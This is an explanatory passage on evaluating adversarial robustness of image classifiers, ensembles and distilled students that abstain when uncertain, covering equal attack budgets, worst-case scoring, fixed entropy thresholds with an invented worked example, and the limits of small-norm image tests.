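A study that compares an ordinary network, an ensemble and the students distilled from it should attack all of them on the same images, chosen in advance. Keeping only images that every model classifies correctly is reasonable when the attack is meant to change the predicted label, but it removes the errors on unmodified images that an attacker targeting uncertainty would try to hide.

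Equal effort is harder to define for an ensemble. A hundred PGD steps on a student take 100 passes forward and back through one network, while the same attack on a five-member teacher takes 500. If both attacks get 100 passes in total, the teacher faces only 20 steps and may look robust for that reason alone. It is better to give both attacks the same number of steps, then double it to check that neither result changes. Carlini and colleagues note that almost any real attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

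The attack on the teacher must also use the loss of its average prediction, because averaging the members' losses was one of the errors in the Bayesian studies. The tester should then try the perturbations made for each model on the other, and count every successful perturbation against a model, regardless of which model it was made for.

Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring a model by its worst result on each image across all attacks, instead of by its accuracy under each attack separately. If one attack fools the model on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools it on images 31 to 60, its accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 70% under the second, but it withstands both on only 40 images.

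Each kind of model also needs several training runs, with a new teacher ensemble for each student where possible. Otherwise, one unusual ensemble could skew the results of every student trained on it. Differences of a point or two, like many of those between students on clean data, mean little unless we know how much results vary between runs.

Raw uncertainty values shouldn't be compared across methods, because each method defines them differently. Each model should instead get its own threshold, set so that all models accept the same share of clean images. Precision-recall scores should also be compared with care when the mix of images differs, because their lowest possible value depends on that mix.

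### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose a student correctly classifies 940 of 1,000 clean test images. The tester sets the entropy threshold so that the student accepts 900 of the 1,000, and keeps that threshold for every attack. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Attack | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 875 | 65 | 35 | 25 |
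| Label | 60 | 140 | 250 | 550 |
| Raised entropy, label kept | 310 | 630 | 50 | 10 |
| Confident error | 190 | 60 | 30 | 720 |

The label attack lowers accuracy the most, to 20%, compared with 25% under the confident-error attack. But the confident-error attack makes the student accept more wrong predictions, 720 compared with 550. It is also harder to detect, because the student accepts 910 images under this attack, too close to the usual 900 for the rejection rate to reveal it.

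Accepted errors should be counted as a share of all 1,000 images, because the attacks change how many images the student accepts. The error rate among accepted predictions would be misleading. It is higher for the label attack (550 of 610, or 90%) than for the confident-error attack (720 of 910, or 79%), although the student accepts more errors under the confident-error attack.

The classifier accepts fewer errors under the attack that raises entropy than under no attack. The attack still does harm, because 630 correct predictions now need a person to check them (second column). A test that reported only accepted errors would not show this extra work.

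If another 40 images give an accepted error only under the label attack, the worst-case count is at least 760. A certificate could give an upper bound on this count. If it proved that no permitted perturbation could produce an accepted error for 100 of the images, the worst-case count would be between 760 and 900.

The threshold has to stay fixed because whoever runs the system must choose it before the attack. A tester who adjusts it after seeing the attacked images measures a defence that nobody could use. The count is still worth repeating for several thresholds chosen on clean data, since a stricter threshold lets through fewer errors but rejects more clean images.

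### What small-norm image tests leave out

A norm limit is a convenient stand-in for changes that people would not notice, but real attackers don't have to stay within it. They can rotate a photograph, put a sticker on an object or change the lighting. These changes can far exceed the limit and still leave the right answer obvious to a person. Carlini and colleagues therefore call the small-norm setting highly limited. They also think a model that fails in it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings, so passing is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in practice.

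Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark of 16 models and nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average robustness had improved.

For a system that abstains, the largest gap in robustness tests may be in how they handle unfamiliar inputs. The usual tests make small changes to a fixed set of unfamiliar images. An attacker who wants a confident answer to a meaningless image can search all possible images for one that the student accepts, so these tests can make the attack look harder than it is.

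Image tests also transfer poorly to other kinds of data. A malware author can rewrite most of a program as long as it still does its harm, so a limit on the size of the change makes little sense. With some data, such as sensor measurements, the attacker can't set each input value freely, so an attack designed for pixels may overstate the danger. Tests on finished models also don't cover attackers who tamper with training, which for a distilled student includes the teacher and the distillation images.
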